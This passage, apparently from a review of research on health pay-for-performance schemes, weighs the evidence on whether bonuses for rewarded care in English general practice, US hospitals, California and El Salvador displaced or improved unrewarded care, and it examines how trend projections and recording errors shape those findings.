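The next table gives the QOF's estimated effects in percentage points. The first set of estimates covers only the direct effects of the payments, and the second also allows for spillovers.

| Checks | Direct effects only | With spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, targeted patients | +15.4 | +19.9 |
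| Paid, untargeted patients | +1.4 | +5.3 |
| Recommended but unpaid, targeted patients | used for comparison | +10.9 |
| Other unpaid, targeted patients | used for comparison | +5.0 |
| Unpaid, untargeted patients | used for comparison | used for comparison |

The estimated direct effects are larger in the second version because the first used a poor comparison. It subtracted the rise in all unpaid checks, even though the QOF had apparently also increased unpaid checks on targeted patients.

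The 5.3-point figure is mostly a direct effect of payment, not a spillover as Francetic and colleagues treat it, because the QOF paid separately for recording blood pressure and smoking in the wider population. The effect was probably smaller than the effect on targeted patients because the rules were looser. One blood pressure reading in five years was enough, and so was one record of smoking at any time. Sutton and colleagues found that practices generally responded less when the rules allowed a longer period.

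Spillovers also mean that the NHS got more for its money. The average practice earned about £20,500 for recording these risk factors and, without counting spillovers, made 411 extra records, or £50 per record. The second version of the estimates counts spillovers, which raises the number of extra records to 819 and lowers the price to £25 each. That is still about three times the £7.78 per record that Sutton and colleagues calculate the scheme was designed to pay.

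The recommended checks rose about twice as much as the other unpaid ones. One likely reason is that a nurse who opened the heart disease template to enter a paid blood pressure reading would also have seen prompts for weight and alcohol. Another likely reason is that the recommended checks were quick, while more than half of the "other" checks were cholesterol tests, which need a blood sample and a laboratory, for patients with high blood pressure. If the templates did matter, unpaid checks may have risen less in practices without them.

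In the journal version, Sutton and colleagues (2010) report no obvious evidence that practices diverted effort away from unpaid work. Recording rose for every risk factor in every group, so there was no large absolute decline. But their method might not detect a smaller diversion away from untargeted patients, because those patients are the comparison group. If the payments made the rate of unpaid checks on untargeted patients 4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, the estimated spillover would be 4 points too high.

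The model also assumes the same yearly rise for all patients, so it can't separate the QOF's effect from an older tendency for recording to improve faster in patients with chronic diseases. Such a tendency is plausible because the practices' templates already drew attention to several of those diseases before 2004. The data end after two years of payments, and the shortfall that Doran and colleagues found in unrewarded measurement appeared in the third year, so the two results need not conflict.

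### Unpaid care for the same patients and for others

Recording five risk factors is a small part of a doctor's work. Researchers who read the full notes of 1,156 patients at 18 English practices examined more of that work, including advice about the risks of painkillers and follow-up appointments for depression. They measured care once in 2003, before the payments, and once in 2005. Sutton and colleagues describe this as the only study before theirs to include unpaid indicators both for conditions in the QOF and for conditions outside it.

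| Indicators | Number | 2003 | 2005 | Share of possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, for asthma and high blood pressure | 6 | 75% | 91% | 64% |
| Unpaid, for asthma and high blood pressure | 15 | 53% | 64% | 23% |
| Unpaid, for osteoarthritis and depression | 15 | 35% | 36% | 2% |

The last column divides each rise by the distance to 100%, because an indicator that starts at 75% has less room to improve than one that starts at 35%. The three groups rank in the same order with or without this adjustment, and it is the order we would expect from joint production. Patients with asthma or high blood pressure were coming in for rewarded checks and got more of the unrewarded ones too, while patients with arthritis or depression had no rewarded visits.

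Better record-keeping is a less likely explanation here than in most QOF research. The researchers searched paper notes as well as computer records and gave credit for any mention of the care, even an abbreviation such as "UWG" for "usual warning given". But a doctor who warned patients in 2003 without recording it would still have scored nothing.

The more serious weakness is that the study measured care only once before the payments began, so nobody can project the earlier trend forward. If unrewarded care for asthma and high blood pressure was already improving by five or six points a year, the whole rise of 11 points would have happened without the QOF. The flat result for arthritis and depression would mean no effect if that care had been flat before 2003, and displacement if it had been improving. The study is good evidence that unrewarded care did better when it was for a condition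 the QOF covered. It cannot establish whether the QOF improved unrewarded care for asthma and high blood pressure, held back care for arthritis and depression, or did neither.

For asthma, Campbell and colleagues had earlier found an improvement of about 10 points over five years, compared with 14 points in the two years of this study. This suggests that improvement sped up somewhat, but the two teams used different sets of indicators, and the 14 points include rewarded care.

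### Readmissions to American hospitals

In the United States, researchers have looked for the same pattern under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Congress created it in March 2010 to reduce how many Medicare patients return to hospital within 30 days of going home. From October 2012, Medicare cut its payments to hospitals with more readmissions than expected after heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The maximum cut was 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments at first and 3% later. Although the program uses penalties rather than bonuses, it could also affect care for the conditions it leaves out.

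Zuckerman and four co-authors (2016) followed 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015. Readmissions fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for targeted conditions and from 15.3% to 13.1% for untargeted ones. Most of the untargeted decline came in the 30 months between the law's passage and the first penalties, when the rate fell by 0.061 percentage points a month, or 1.8 points in all. Before the law passed, it was falling by 0.008 points a month, a trend that would have produced a fall of about 0.2 points over those 30 months. The rate almost levelled off after the penalties began. The targeted rate followed the same pattern but fell faster between the law's passage and the first penalties.

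Shared investment could explain this. A hospital that starts planning discharges more carefully or phoning patients at home may find it simpler to do so for everyone. Demiralp, He and Koenig (2018), in *Further evidence on the system-wide effects of the hospital readmissions reduction program*, found that the hospitals with the largest falls in targeted readmissions also had larger falls in untargeted ones. Among untargeted conditions, readmissions fell more in neurology and surgery than in heart and lung conditions, which are medically similar to the targeted ones. This suggests hospital-wide changes, because if staff had mainly been learning to treat heart failure and pneumonia better, readmissions would more likely have fallen most for the similar heart and lung conditions.

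The evidence on patients with other insurance is mixed. Researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported in *Federal Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Intended to Address Readmission Rates for Medicare* (2019) that readmissions for the three conditions also fell faster among patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, but not among the privately insured. Demiralp and colleagues found no change in the trend for non-Medicare patients in Florida and California.

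The main objection is that readmissions may have been falling everywhere for other reasons. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, traced part of the fall to a change in paperwork. Published rates are adjusted for how ill patients are, which analysts judge from the diagnoses on past hospital claims. Around January 2011, Medicare raised the maximum number of diagnoses on a claim from about ten to 25. Patients then appeared sicker, so the adjusted readmission rate dropped even if just as many returned to hospital. When Ody and colleagues counted only the first nine diagnoses throughout, the extra fall in targeted readmissions shrank by 48%.

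The remaining fall in readmissions was proportionally about the same for targeted conditions, for untargeted conditions, and at small hospitals exempt from the penalties. Ody and colleagues conclude that either the programme did nothing or it reduced readmissions across the whole system by about half as much as people had thought. This comparison can't separate the two possibilities, because a spillover that reaches every condition and hospital looks the same as a national trend.

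Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, think the national trend is the more plausible explanation. Hospitals were increasingly keeping patients "under observation", which can involve the same ward and staff as an admission but does not count as one. When the team counted these stays, the fall in untargeted readmissions shrank from 1.13 points to 0.76. They also found that readmissions for the three targeted conditions fell by about half a point more at exempt hospitals than at hospitals facing penalties, and they cite a similar decline in Canada, which had no such programme. The link that Demiralp and colleagues found within hospitals doesn't rule out a national trend, because a hospital that was improving for any reason would probably improve on both targeted and untargeted conditions.

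A randomised experiment avoids the problem. Medicare randomly chose which metropolitan areas would get bundled payments, which make a hospital responsible for the cost of a whole episode of care, in this case a hip or knee replacement and the recovery from it. J-PAL's *The Spillover Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform* gives the sample as 171 areas. The reform applied only to patients in traditional Medicare, but Einav and three co-authors (2020) found in *Randomized trial shows healthcare payment reform has equal-sized spillover effects on patients* that it had effects of similar size on patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative. A national trend can't explain the difference between areas with and without the reform, because it would have affected both. *The spillover effects of Medicare's comprehensive care for joint replacement (CJR) model* reports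 that California hospitals in the scheme also sent more patients straight home after surgery, including patients the scheme did not cover.

This is strong evidence that an incentive can change care for patients outside a scheme, but much weaker evidence about different kinds of care. Those patients were having the same operation in the same hospitals, and a surgical team has little reason to keep a separate routine for each insurer. Medicare later added hip and knee replacements to the readmission penalties but left out back operations. *Comparison of Hospital Readmission After Total Hip and Total Knee Arthroplasty vs Spinal Surgery* found that between 2010 and 2015, unadjusted readmissions fell from 4.8% to 4.1% after the joint replacements, but only from 7.4% to 7.3% after the back operations.

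### Dementia payments and what patients noticed

Most of these studies measure what is recorded in codes or claims. Two English schemes for diagnosing dementia give a rare chance to compare such measures with patients' opinions. The first ran for three years from April 2013 and paid practices to assess patients at risk. The second ran alongside it for six months from October 2014 and encouraged practices to find more undiagnosed patients, for example in care homes. *Incentive schemes to increase dementia diagnoses in primary care in England* (Liu et al., 2019) studied 7,079 practices over ten years, using difference-in-differences to compare practices that joined with practices that did not. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

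| Outcome | Three-year scheme | Six-month scheme |
|---|---|---|
| QOF clinical indicators other than dementia | +0.74 | +0.43 |
| Yearly review of patients with known dementia | +1.30 | no clear effect |
| Doctor listened, involved the patient and showed concern | −0.53 | no clear effect |
| Doctor gave the patient enough time | −0.36 | no clear effect |
| Doctor explained tests and treatments | −0.37 | +0.27 |
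| Patient had confidence and trust in the doctor | −0.52 | no clear effect |
| Patient usually saw the preferred doctor | no clear effect | −0.66 |

Liu and colleagues call the result in the first row a beneficial spillover and suggest that practices may have spent the extra funds on other areas of care. But the QOF was already paying for these other indicators, so they were unrewarded only by the dementia schemes. The result is therefore evidence that one payment need not undermine the work another payment supports, but not that care improved where no scheme had ever paid for it.

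The survey answers come closer to measuring care that was never rewarded, and the clear changes in them were small and mostly for the worse. A fall of half a percentage point means that about one more patient in 200 did not give the favourable answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that dementia assessments left less time for other patients, though they could not tell which patients had become less satisfied.

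Both the gains and the losses were estimated by comparison with the few practices that never joined the three-year scheme, about 106 or 1.5% of the total. These practices are probably unusual, since they turned down money from a nearly universal scheme. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the higher clinical scores may partly reflect how well organised the joiners were. This is a less convincing explanation for the survey results, since there is no obvious reason for better-organised practices to lose their patients' trust.

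### How far the gains reach

In British general practice, the clearest gains in care that was never rewarded were in quick, easily recorded tasks for patients who were already coming in for rewarded ones. The American gains reached other patients, but involved the same operation or measured outcome that was rewarded. Unrewarded care barely changed when it shared neither patients nor tasks with rewarded care, as with arthritis and depression in the 18 English practices.

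Even the gains in recording may have helped patients less than it appears. Recording how much a patient drinks is a first step towards helping, but the help itself might require a long conversation and perhaps several more appointments. Sutton and colleagues counted the records but had no measure of how many heavy drinkers then got any help.

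## The view that spillovers are small or artefacts of measurement

Reports of displacement and improvement both come mainly from medical records, and most depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the payments. Sceptics of both point to studies that looked for spillovers and found little. They also argue that some of the best-known effects may come from how researchers project trends, or from changes in what staff write down.

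### Bonuses for Californian medical groups

*Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) studied groups of doctors in California that had contracts with PacifiCare, a large health insurer. In 2002 PacifiCare began offering bonuses for five measures of care, including screening for cervical and breast cancer. A group of average size could earn up to about $30,000 a year, but PacifiCare supplied only about 15% of the groups' income from fixed payments per patient. In 2003 it joined five other insurers in a larger scheme. Together they supplied about 60% of that income, and potential bonuses grew roughly tenfold.

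PacifiCare also worked with medical groups in Washington and Oregon, where it published the same quality reports but paid no bonuses. Mullen and colleagues used these groups as the comparison in a difference-in-differences analysis of care from 2000 to 2004. They estimate that the larger scheme raised cervical screening by 3.5 percentage points in its first year and 6.0 in its second. No other rewarded measure improved consistently. The table gives their estimates for four unrewarded measures.

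| Unrewarded measure | Small scheme (2002) | Larger scheme, 2003 | Larger scheme, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia screening for young women | −2.5 | −5.3 | rewarded from this year |
| ACE inhibitors (a heart drug) for heart failure | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Appropriate use of antibiotics | −0.6 | −2.1 | −4.0 |
| Proper management of cholesterol drugs | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

"Can You Get What You Pay For?" concludes that the payments brought neither a major improvement in quality nor a notable disruption. But its chlamydia result looks a lot like displacement. Between 2001 and 2003, average screening rates rose from 16.2% to 20.2% in California and from 11.6% to 22.8% in the two northern states. The insurers then began paying for chlamydia screening, and in 2004 California reached 27.6%, overtaking the comparison groups' 25.7%.

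The northern states may have had a local reason to improve, such as a screening campaign. Mullen and colleagues report a similar problem with childhood vaccination, which appeared to rise by 3 points in California under the small scheme only because it had dipped in the north. The chlamydia result is more robust, because screening in California also fell below its own earlier trend.

The other three results are weaker evidence of no effect than they seem. How large an effect a null result can rule out depends on its standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. By the usual rule, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. That is 1 percentage point for cholesterol drugs in 2004, which is quite precise, but 6.3 points for antibiotics, where there were only five comparison groups. Doran and colleagues found an average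 shortfall of 5.6 points in unrewarded measurement under the QOF, so the Californian study could easily have missed an effect of that size on antibiotics.

The bonuses also changed rewarded care so little that any spillover would have been small. In the multitask model with γ at 0.5, a bonus that raises paid work by 3.5 units lowers unpaid work by only 1.75 units, which is hard to detect even though the tasks compete strongly. Rosenthal and Frank (2006) reviewed earlier schemes and found little evidence that they worked. They suggest that the bonuses may have been too small, and that many payers covered only a fraction of a doctor's patients. The QOF differed on both counts, so a null result from California is weak evidence about spillovers there.

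### A randomised trial in El Salvador

*In-kind incentives and health worker performance* (Bernal and Martinez, 2020) reports an experiment with 75 community health teams. The researchers randomly chose 38 teams to earn rewards for meeting targets on 11 measures of care for mothers and children. Every six months, a successful team could choose $650 to $1,000 worth of goods for its workplace, such as a laptop, an air conditioner or a microwave. The other teams received the same feedback and public recognition but had to wait a year before they could earn rewards.

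Rewarded care improved by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, depending on the type of care. Household surveys also measured three unrewarded services, which were detection of diabetes, high blood pressure and cervical cancer in women aged 15 to 49. These rose by 0.02 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.031, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.08. If 30% of women normally had one of these checks, a fall of 0.04 standard deviations would be about 2 percentage points.

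This null result is much more informative than most of the Californian ones. The rewards clearly changed the care they targeted, and random assignment meant the comparison did not depend on a projected trend. The answers came from patients' households, so careless coding cannot explain them. The trial rules out a large loss in these three services over one year.

However, it covers very little of what the teams did, since they were responsible for about 300 services. The shortfall under the QOF also took longer than a year to appear. In addition, the comparison teams knew they would become eligible for rewards later. If they had already started to concentrate on the 11 targets, any displacement would be partly hidden, because both groups would be neglecting the same services.

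Some QOF results also point to small effects. For the ten never-rewarded prescribing indicators, Ho and colleagues found a median change of only −0.2 points after three years. They also cite studies in which patients with rewarded conditions consulted their practice more often once the QOF began, while consultations across all patients did not change. The unchanged total does not rule out displacement, because other patients must have come less often unless the extra visits were too few to detect.

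### Projecting the trend in a blood sugar test

The main British evidence for displacement compares unrewarded care with its projected trend, and the result can depend heavily on how researchers draw that trend. One of the never-rewarded indicators in the study by Doran and colleagues was the share of patients with coronary heart disease who had a blood sugar test on record. This share rose from 27.5% in 2000–01 to 39.9% in 2001–02 and 52.6% in 2002–03, and had reached 85.9% by 2006–07. The study counts the 2006–07 figure as a significant shortfall because it was below the projected trend.

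The simplest projection is a straight line that rises by about 12.55 points a year and passes through the average rate, 40.0%, in the middle year, 2001–02. Five years later, the line reaches 40.0 + 5 × 12.55, or about 103%, which is impossible.

Doran and colleagues avoided this problem by using a logit scale, which replaces each rate p with the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). On this scale a steady rise turns into smaller and smaller gains in percentage points as the rate approaches 100%. The three early rates become −0.97, −0.41 and 0.10. They rise by 0.537 a year around an average of −0.425, so the projection for 2006–07 is

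−0.425 + 5 × 0.537 = 2.26

Converted back to a percentage, that is 91%, which makes the shortfall about 5 points. The paper projects 95.5%, probably because the team used each practice's rate rather than a line through the overall averages. It reports a shortfall of 5.0 points, not the simple difference of 9.6, because the team calculated it on the logit scale.

Even the logit line assumes that practices could eventually test everyone, but some patients never come in and others refuse blood tests. Practices were also paid to test cholesterol in the same group of patients, and that rate levelled off at 89.1%. If the highest achievable rate for blood sugar were 90%, a logit curve that flattens out there would project 84% for 2006–07, and the shortfall would become a gain of almost 2 points. The true ceiling may well be higher, because any blood sugar test since diagnosis counted, whereas a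 cholesterol test had to be from the past 15 months, but three early measurements are too few to determine it.

The next table repeats these calculations for two other never-rewarded indicators, using the averages in the paper.

| Indicator | 2000–01 to 2002–03 | Straight line | Logit line | Logit line, 90% ceiling | Recorded, 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar test, coronary heart disease | 27.5%, 39.9%, 52.6% | 103% | 91% | 84% | 85.9% |
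| Cholesterol test, peripheral arterial disease | 16.3%, 22.7%, 30.7% | 59% | 70% | 67% | 53.7% |
| Drug treatment, osteoporosis | 31.5%, 37.9%, 44.7% | 71% | 71% | 69% | 59.4% |

For patients with peripheral arterial disease, the recorded rate is below all three projections. The straight line also gives the smallest shortfall here, because a logit line gets steeper until it passes 50%. For osteoporosis, all three methods give a shortfall of about 10 to 12 points. But doctors may have had another reason to prescribe less. The indicator counted hormone replacement therapy as a treatment, and large studies published in 2002 and 2003 linked the therapy to breast cancer.

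So the choice of scale could account for the whole shortfall in blood sugar tests, but not for every shortfall in the study. In their review, Ho and colleagues handled the same problem cautiously by giving no three-year estimate when a trend pointed to more than 100%. This is the main reason their figures for newly rewarded care cover 83 indicators after one year but only 72 after three.

### The exchange in the BMJ

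Soon after the *BMJ* published the study by Doran and colleagues in 2011, Wharam, Serumaga and Soumerai objected in an online response that it had only three measurements from before the scheme and no control group. They thought improvement would almost certainly have levelled off anyway. They also thought most doctors would probably rank the rewarded tasks as more important even without payment, so rewarded and unrewarded care might have diverged regardless. Practices might also have recorded rewarded work more carefully than the rest.

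Doran and colleagues replied that August that interrupted time series was the best design available without a control group, and that Serumaga and Soumerai had used it in their own study of blood pressure care. But that study had 48 monthly measurements from before the scheme, which show the earlier trend much more reliably than three yearly ones. Doran's team also pointed out that their model did level off as rates rose. This answers part of the criticism, but their model levels off towards 100%, and the criticism still holds if care was levelling off towards a lower ceiling.

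On priorities, the team replied that guidelines recommended every activity in the study. They noted that the four activities with the highest rates in 2002–03 never entered the QOF, and took this as a sign that practices valued unrewarded work too. This argument is weak because all four involved avoiding a drug, such as not giving beta blockers to patients with asthma, and a practice can score 98% on that without much thought. The team argued more convincingly that if doctors' priorities were shifting for other reasons, it would be a remarkable coincidence for rewarded care to jump in the year payments began. But this supports only an effect on rewarded care, because unrewarded care kept to its trend that year and did not fall behind until later.

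The team's check on the years before the QOF does little to settle the dispute. For the blood sugar indicator, a straight line through the first two years predicts 52.3% for the third, and a logit line predicts 53.7%. The recorded figure was 52.6%. Both methods pass the check, but their predictions for 2006–07 differ by about 12 percentage points.

A family doctor who had worked under the QOF also wrote in to ask, "Why should this rate follow any particular line?" He considered most of the unrewarded indicators unimportant. When a young man came in with an injured back, for example, he saw little reason to take the man's blood pressure and preferred to spend the time on advice about lifting, which nobody records in a searchable form. If he is right, a shortfall on some of these indicators might reflect good judgement. But he also declared that he was greatly in favour of the QOF, and cholesterol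 tests for patients with narrowed arteries are harder to dismiss as unimportant.

A newer method may eventually avoid the argument over trends. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025), in *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, show how to estimate whether doctors' tasks help or hinder each other even when every doctor has the same contract. The method works if the payment rate changes at set points, as it does at the QOF's upper and lower thresholds. They describe the existing evidence on this question as limited.

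### When the record and the care differ

*Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* likens the steps between a consultation and a research dataset to a food chain, in which contamination at one step affects all the later ones. For care to appear in the dataset, it has to happen, someone has to record it, and software has to find the record. Researchers usually see only the dataset, so they count unrecorded care as care that did not happen.

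The QOF treats blood pressure targets in the same way. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, of whom 70 have it under control. In the first year it records readings for 80 patients, including 56 of those under control, and scores 56%. In the second year it records readings for 90, including 63 under control, and scores 63%. The score rises by 7 points although nobody's blood pressure has changed.

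The trial in El Salvador is a rare case where the size of the gap can be measured, because Bernal and Martinez could compare medical records with household surveys in 33 areas. Before the rewards began, 61% of women had a timely check after giving birth according to the records, but 92% according to the surveys. The clinic records left out the many checks that community health workers did at home. The rewards then appeared to raise the rate by 12 percentage points in the records and 6 in the surveys. The difference could be due to chance, but better record-keeping probably accounts for some of it.

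Sometimes a reading is recorded but its accuracy is doubtful. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings which counted towards QOF payments were lower than readings at other times of the year, and tended to match the target. Researchers examined this in the records of 107,148 patients, after the QOF temporarily set a stricter target for younger people with high blood pressure. The share of patients recorded as exactly at the new target rose by 3.1 percentage points to 16.6%. When a first reading missed the stricter target, doctors became 8.8 percentage points more likely to take another. They also treated patients more intensively, although prescribing of blood pressure drugs rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

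A second reading can be good practice because blood pressure varies from minute to minute. But if doctors repeat only the readings that fail, scores rise even when patients' blood pressure has not improved. A patient with an even chance of passing each reading has a 75% chance of passing at least one of two.

Inventing data outright seems to be much less common. The doctors' magazine Pulse covered a government-funded study in which an NHS manager described a family doctor who had fraudulently recorded 48 blood pressure readings in half an hour. The committee that represents family doctors said gaming was extremely rare.

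Blood pressure readings can also be badly wrong when no target payment explains the error. *Pilot Study of Intelligent Office Blood Pressure Measurement Model in Shanghai, China* reported that 90.2% of patients had controlled blood pressure under the conventional method and 42.0% under a new automated system. Other studies have found that automated readings are lower than ordinary clinic ones, so the size and even the direction of the error vary from place to place.

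Rounding a reading down to the target makes rewarded care look better than it is. It doesn't directly affect figures for unrewarded care, since nobody earns anything by adjusting those readings, but it makes comparisons between the two misleading.

### How recording errors affect findings on unrewarded care

Recording errors can create the appearance of either displacement or improvement, depending on what changed and when.

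| Change in recording | Apparent effect on never-rewarded care |
|---|---|
| Staff stop coding unpaid work that they still do | Displacement |
| Staff begin to code unpaid work that they already did | Improvement |
| Computerisation before the scheme made the earlier trend too steep | Displacement |
| Staff code only rewarded work more fully | No change, but a wider gap between rewarded and unrewarded care |

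The gains that Sutton and colleagues found in Scottish practices are most vulnerable to the second of these errors. A nurse who had always asked patients about drinking might have begun to record the answer because a template prompted her. When payments end, an apparent decline in the care they rewarded may also partly be a decline in coding, although blood tests have declined as well.

Blood tests are better evidence than tick-boxes because laboratories mostly send results electronically to the practice's computer, so a test that a doctor has ordered is usually recorded even if no one at the practice types anything. Smoking status, by contrast, is entered by the practice itself, which is paid for recording it.

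In the study by Doran and colleagues, seven of the nine measurement indicators that were never rewarded were blood tests, and all seven finished significantly below their projected trends. The other two, blood pressure in younger adults and weight in patients with osteoarthritis, did not. If practices had still done the unpaid work but stopped recording it, the shortfall should have appeared in these two measurements, which staff enter by hand. Wharam and colleagues objected that the team had no data directly from laboratories, but it's hard to see why missing results would have affected unpaid tests in particular.

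Computerisation is a more serious alternative explanation. The family doctor who wrote to the *BMJ* recalled that much of the improvement between 2001 and 2004 came from recording existing work on the computer in a searchable form. If this accounts for part of the steep early rise in blood tests, the rise was bound to slow once most results were reaching the computer, and the projections from it were too high. Doran and colleagues dropped indicators for which electronic laboratory reporting had changed substantially, but smaller changes may have remained.

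The rewarded tests give this explanation some support. Five of the eight rewarded blood tests also finished significantly below projection, and no other rewarded measurements did, which suggests that blood testing was slowing in general. On average, the rewarded tests ended 0.6 points above projection and the unrewarded tests 5.4 points below. Payment probably contributed to this 6-point gap, but it may have done so either by displacing unrewarded tests or by keeping up the rewarded ones during a slowdown that affected all tests.

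### Null results that nobody reports

The selection of papers may also make spillovers look more common than they are, and better records would not solve this. In the review by Francetic and colleagues, 98 of 122 papers (80%) had significant results, but this high share may partly reflect the exclusion of papers that mention spillovers only in passing. A study that checked one unrewarded measure, found no change and mentioned this only briefly would have been left out. The true share of schemes with a detectable spillover could therefore be much lower than 80%.

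Selective reporting also exaggerates the size of the effects. Mullen and colleagues' estimate for antibiotics in 2004 had a standard error of 2.2 points. With that standard error, an estimate must be at least 4.4 points from zero to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect were a loss of 2 points, every significant estimate would be more than twice the size of the true effect. Readers who saw only significant results from small studies would think modest spillovers were large.

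This bias inflates both good and bad spillovers, so we can't infer from it which are more common. Francetic and colleagues add that small studies can miss real effects. Researchers can remedy both problems by choosing the unrewarded measures before they see the data, including enough patients and practices to detect a modest change, and publishing the result whatever it is.

### The findings that hold up best

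The sceptics have a good case against large, general spillovers. The trial in El Salvador found no loss in three unrewarded services, and the average shortfall under the QOF is less certain because it relies on projections that are open to question. The evidence for widespread improvement is also weaker, because the clearest gains were in items that staff could record with a few keystrokes.

A few findings are harder to explain away. Cholesterol tests for patients with peripheral arterial disease fell short of the trend on every scale in the table, and the figures did not depend on doctors entering data by hand. These tests, at 53.7%, and thyroid tests for patients with dementia, at 19.4%, both had plenty of room to rise. Something slowed their growth, although without a comparison group nobody can be sure that it was the QOF. The fall in chlamydia screening in California was measured against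 a comparison group, and it reversed when the insurers began to reward screening. Doubts about coding also don't apply to the small loss of continuity that English patients reported in surveys.

Measured effects may also be small because of when the QOF began. Another correspondent in the *BMJ* pointed out that NHS spending was growing quickly at the time, so practices could hire staff for the rewarded work without cutting much else. Under those conditions, the scheme mostly displaced new services that practices would otherwise have started, which no indicator would measure. He expected the losses to become more noticeable when money was tight.

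## What decides whether unrewarded care gains or loses

In the multitask model, a single number, γ, determines whether a bonus for paid care lowers or raises unpaid care. Some of the evidence implies a positive γ, some a negative one, and some a value close to zero. These findings are compatible if γ differs from task to task. An unpaid task might compete with paid work for beds and nurses but also benefit from skills that doctors pick up through paid work. A study that averages over many tasks could then find a fall, a rise or no change in unpaid care. Checking this idea requires a scheme in which unrewarded care gained where the shared skills mattered more and lost where the competition for resources did. The most thorough attempt concerns hospitals in north-west England.

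### The Advancing Quality scheme

Advancing Quality began in October 2008, and all 24 of the region's eligible hospital trusts (NHS organisations that each run one or more hospitals) joined. It rewarded care for three emergencies (heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia) and three planned operations (heart bypass, hip replacement and knee replacement). In the first year, the best-scoring quarter of hospitals received an extra 4% on their normal payments for this care, the next quarter received 2%, and the rest received nothing. From April 2010, the NHS instead withheld part of each hospital's income and released it only if the hospital reached a fixed standard. The scheme also supplied training and software, and hospitals appointed coordinators who chased doctors about the targets. The money at stake was £3.2 million a year, or about £133,000 per trust, which would not pay for many extra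 staff.

Evaluations disagreed about how the scheme affected the conditions it left out. The first, published in 2012, compared the north-west with the rest of England over the scheme's first 18 months. For the three emergency conditions that the scheme rewarded, the death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the north-west. For six conditions outside the scheme, such as intestinal obstruction and duodenal ulcer, the rate rose by 0.39 points relative to the rest of England, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

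Kreif, Grieve and colleagues (2015), in *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*, doubted that death rates in the two parts of the country had been moving in parallel. They built a "synthetic" north-west, a weighted mix of hospitals elsewhere whose death rates had matched the region's in the six quarters before the scheme. With this comparison, the estimated benefit for paid conditions shrank to 0.45 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the estimated harm for unpaid conditions grew to 0.90 points and became significant.

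In *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England*, Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014) followed the hospitals for longer and found that the benefit for paid conditions had not lasted. But by then, deaths from two unpaid conditions, alcoholic liver disease and acute kidney failure, had fallen more in the north-west than elsewhere.

### Linking 3.7 million patients to their doctors

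These evaluations compared whole hospitals, so they could not show whether a patient's own doctor made a difference. In *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (2025), Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues linked each patient to the doctor in charge. They studied 3,687,573 emergency patients admitted between October 2007 and September 2011 with any of 50 conditions outside the scheme, and left out anyone who also had an emergency condition that the scheme rewarded. The patients had 6,601 doctors at 144 trusts, and 915 of those doctors worked in the north-west. The researchers measured deaths within 30 days of admission, in hospital or at home.

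The team first used data on patients in the rest of England to build a formula that uses age, other illnesses, hospital, date and other factors to predict a patient's risk of dying. They then applied the formula to patients in the north-west and measured how the difference between actual and predicted deaths changed when the scheme began.

On average, the death rate rose by 0.221 percentage points relative to the prediction, but the rise was not statistically significant (standard error 0.125). It was a smaller fall than expected rather than an actual increase, since the unadjusted rate fell from 6.5% to 6.2% in the north-west and from 6.9% to 6.3% elsewhere.

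Part of this rise may reflect which doctors treated which patients. In the north-west, the share of these patients treated by doctors working in their contracted specialty fell from 94.0% to 88.7%, while elsewhere it hardly changed. When Britteon and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors and specialties, the estimate shrank to 0.070 points. This suggests that hospitals moved some of these patients to less suitable doctors. The paper's discussion section says that this reallocation contributed to the harm, as the figures imply, although one sentence in the results section says that it lowered mortality. Both estimates are imprecise, so the contribution could be much smaller or larger than the difference between them.

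An average effect of 0.070 points looks like no spillover at all. But the team then divided it according to how many targeted patients each doctor treated per quarter, and how many the doctor's colleagues in the same specialty treated. In percentage points, they estimate:

change in death rate = 0.321 − 0.008 × own targeted patients − 0.001 × colleagues' targeted patients

The last term is indistinguishable from zero. The other two are statistically significant, with standard errors of 0.114 and 0.002. If neither a doctor nor the doctor's colleagues treated any targeted patients, about three more of the doctor's patients in every thousand died than expected. The average doctor in the north-west treated 33.2 targeted patients per quarter. Multiplying this by 0.008 gives a reduction of about 0.266 points, which the paper reports as 0.264 because it uses the unrounded figure. Leaving out the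 term for colleagues, the net effect for the average doctor's patients is

0.321 − 0.264 = 0.057 percentage points

The two effects cancel out at about 40 targeted patients per quarter. For a doctor with 60, the formula gives a death rate 0.16 points lower than expected. However, most patients in the study had a doctor who treated few or no targeted patients, so the average doctor is a poor guide to the typical patient's outcome. The formula implies that most patients fared worse, while a smaller number whose doctors treated many targeted patients fared better.

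### Diverted resources and individual learning

Britteon and colleagues infer that hospitals diverted resources away from unpaid patients while individual doctors learned from treating paid ones. Unpaid patients did best when their doctors were the most heavily involved, whereas they would have done worst if doctors had simply moved their own time and effort to paid patients. The patients who did worst had doctors with no paid patients, so the cause was probably something that a whole hospital shares, such as beds, scanners or nursing time. Other researchers had interviewed staff and found that some hospitals reorganised emergency care to identify and follow up targeted patients faster.

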